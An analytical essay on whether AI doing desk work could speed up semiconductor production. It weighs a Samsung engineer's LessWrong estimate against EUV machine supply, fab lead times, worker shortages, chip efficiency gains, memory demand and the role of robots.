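In a LessWrong post, an engineer who develops AI tools for a Samsung chip factory in the United States estimates how much chip production would speed up if AI could do all desk work at ten times human speed. Chip output now grows by about 7 per cent a year, and output of the most advanced chips by about 14 per cent. The engineer thinks such AI would raise these growth rates by only 20 to 30 per cent over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 to about 17 or 18 per cent a year, so after three years factories would be making 8 to 11 per cent more of them than without the AI.

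Even if AI did all the planning and analysis, the physical work would still take time. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in a fab. New concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and builders cannot install equipment until the structure is ready. Engineers have to run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that develop slowly. They also need test wafers to learn why chips fail. AI would help most with finding the causes of defects, planning construction and training technicians.

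The engineer calls the 20 to 30 per cent figure "ultimately a guess", based on personal experience and on reading about how long fabs take to build. The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident in the post's account of the bottlenecks, but much less confident in its assumptions about AI. The post does not calculate how much each bottleneck affects growth, so a reader who accepts all of them could still arrive at a different figure.

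The post also gives two conflicting figures for ASML's output of EUV machines, about 65 a quarter and about 65 a year. The yearly figure is right for 2026. The quarterly one probably comes from sales of all lithography machines. ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new machines in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third, but most of these were older types. Only nine of the third-quarter machines used EUV, according to Particle.news' *ASML Posts Q3 Beat, Raises Outlook on EUV Strength and High‑NA Progress*. The correction slightly strengthens the argument, since EUV machines are scarcer than the quarterly figure implies.

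ASML's plans are a more serious problem for the engineer's estimate. If chipmakers had 275 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and ASML builds 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years, the number in use will grow by about 25 per cent a year. That is faster than the 17 or 18 per cent the engineer expects for advanced chips, even with help from very capable AI. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because newer processes use EUV for more layers, so each wafer takes more machine time. But higher demand alone seems to have sped up the supply of machines considerably, which suggests that cautious planning caused some of the limit.

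The estimate also covers only two to three years, which makes it less relevant to a longer feedback loop. A new fab started today would barely be finished by then, so even AI that halved construction times would have little effect on output. After ten years the effect could be much larger. The engineer says the conclusion would change if AI helped ASML to build more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. If ASML reached 200 a year in 2028 and stayed there, chipmakers would have about 1,025 machines by 2030. On Patel's arithmetic, they could then make about 290 gigawatts of AI chips a year, which is 45 per cent more than his original estimate but not an explosion in chip numbers.

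### Longer projects and scarce workers

Chipmakers also need fabs to house the machines. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new leading-edge fab, because it also counts permits and other preparation. It estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment.

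Epoch AI uses such figures to argue that growth in AI computing will slow down. A company that wants a few thousand chips can rent them almost at once. To get tens of thousands, it has to buy them, which takes about half a year. For several hundred thousand, it usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At the largest scale, it would have to wait for new fabs. On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result.

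Longer lead times slow growth only if companies wait for the results of one project before paying for the next. Epoch AI thinks investors will wait, because a thousandfold expansion would cost far too much to risk all at once. If the leading AI companies' computing kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as it has recently, one of them would own about a trillion dollars' worth of computing by around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035. It is confident about the direction of the effect but less so about the size, and allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

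Forecasts for the next year do not yet show the slowdown. Patel says OpenAI ended 2025 with about two gigawatts and expects it to have ten by the end of 2027, which would again be growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Companies have ordered chips, turbines and buildings years ahead without waiting to see what the last data centre earned. Epoch AI's argument could still hold, because the longest lead times apply to even larger expansions, but investors have so far been bolder than Epoch AI assumed.

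In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that expanding manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034, because of a shortage of skilled workers. They also think production could grow well beyond its present level.

A limit of 10³⁶ operations rules out only extreme growth. Running nonstop at 10¹³ operations per joule, a gigawatt of Rubin chips can do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Even if chipmakers added 200 gigawatts every year from 2026 through 2034, far more than they can make in the early years, the chips would have done only about 3 × 10³³ operations in total by then, less than a three-hundredth of the limit. Patel's machine count is therefore a much tighter constraint, unless chips improve enormously.

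The sources disagree about whether workers are scarce. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are not a serious constraint, because basic courses take only 8 to 10 weeks and AI could improve the training. Patel thinks Zeiss and similar companies cannot quickly replace their specialists or add more. Both could be right, since a technician who maintains standard equipment needs much less experience than someone who finishes EUV mirrors. The difference matters because AI could relieve a shortage of knowledge sooner than a shortage of people to do the physical work.

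### More computation from each wafer

Better chips can make up for scarce machines because AI companies ultimately want computation, and the number of wafers is only one part of that:

new computation per year = (EUV passes per year ÷ passes per wafer) × computation per wafer

Doubling the computation from each wafer has the same effect as doubling the number of EUV machines, if the new chips need no extra passes through the machines. Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts leaves out this gain because it measures electricity. Chips that did twice as much work per joule would double the computation possible with those 200 gigawatts.

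Recent gains from better chips have been larger than the expected growth in EUV machines. The number of machines is expected to grow from 275 to 700 by the end of 2030, a 2.5-fold increase in five years. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, peak speed per die in the best number format rose about ninefold. At that rate, it would rise 15-fold in five years, or about sixfold without the switch to a 4-bit format. Some of the improvement came from higher power, and the gain per EUV pass is smaller because newer processes need more passes. The gain per pass would probably still exceed the growth in machines.

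Better connections between chips can also improve performance without more advanced wafers. TSMC makes Blackwell on nearly the same process as the H100's generation, yet Patel estimates that Blackwell has about a 20-fold advantage when each user of a large language model receives 100 tokens a second. He attributes this mainly to data moving faster between its processors. The advantage is smaller at lower speeds. It came from the kind of design work that AI can speed up first.

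Better processors can only partly substitute for more machines, because making memory uses the machines too. In Patel's estimate, 0.9 million of the 2 million passes per gigawatt are for wafers other than the 3 nm ones, mostly memory. If each 3 nm wafer provided twice as much computation, but each unit of computation needed as much memory as before, the same amount of computation would take 1.45 million passes instead of 2 million. The existing machines could then supply 1.4 times as much computation. Even with infinitely good processors, they could supply only 2.2 times as much. Memory makers are also getting more bandwidth from each wafer, so the actual limit is higher.

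Older fabs could also help ease the shortage. Patel's interviewer suggested bringing back 7 nm processes that don't need EUV and using them for modern designs, which might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel thinks this could happen if AI companies are desperate enough, but considers it unlikely. A large model would have to run on more chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. It can travel at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Some of Rubin's improvements also wouldn't fit on a 7 nm chip.

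A shortage of machines could also slow research. Chipmakers use the same machines for test wafers and products, so a fab that has sold all its output loses revenue whenever engineers use one for an experiment. AI that proposed many more experiments would make this conflict worse, unless it also found ways to learn more from each wafer.

### Robots

The Samsung engineer expects humanoid robots to help little inside fabs, because automated systems already carry and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. Chipmakers would need evidence that robots make fewer expensive mistakes than technicians, and even perfect robots might increase output by less than 1 per cent.

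Robots might help more outside the fab, where people still do much of the work. Suppose construction takes 30 months, and robots working day and night could do 24 months of that work three times as fast. Construction would then take 14 months. Robots could also assemble machine parts, and if one learned to finish mirrors as well as a Zeiss specialist, companies could copy its software to other robots. Chip production would then depend on how fast companies could build robots and equipment, instead of how fast they could train people. Epoch AI agrees that robots could shorten lead times but calls this very speculative.

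xAI's first Colossus data centre shows that some building projects can go much faster without robots. The company finished it in 122 days, when projects of that size typically took one to two years. A fab is far more complicated, and no amount of speed on the building site would help if the EUV machines arrived late. Robots would therefore need to speed up the work of ASML's suppliers as well as the construction of fabs.

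Robots also need chips. Patel warns that millions of robots would take advanced chips away from data centres, because a robot running on a battery needs very efficient processors. The loss would probably be small at first. Ten million robots with 200-watt processors would need 2 gigawatts of chips, or 1 per cent of Patel's yearly ceiling for 2030. Efficient chips may use several times as much silicon per watt, but the robots would still need only a few per cent of a year's production, and less if larger models in data centres did most of their planning.
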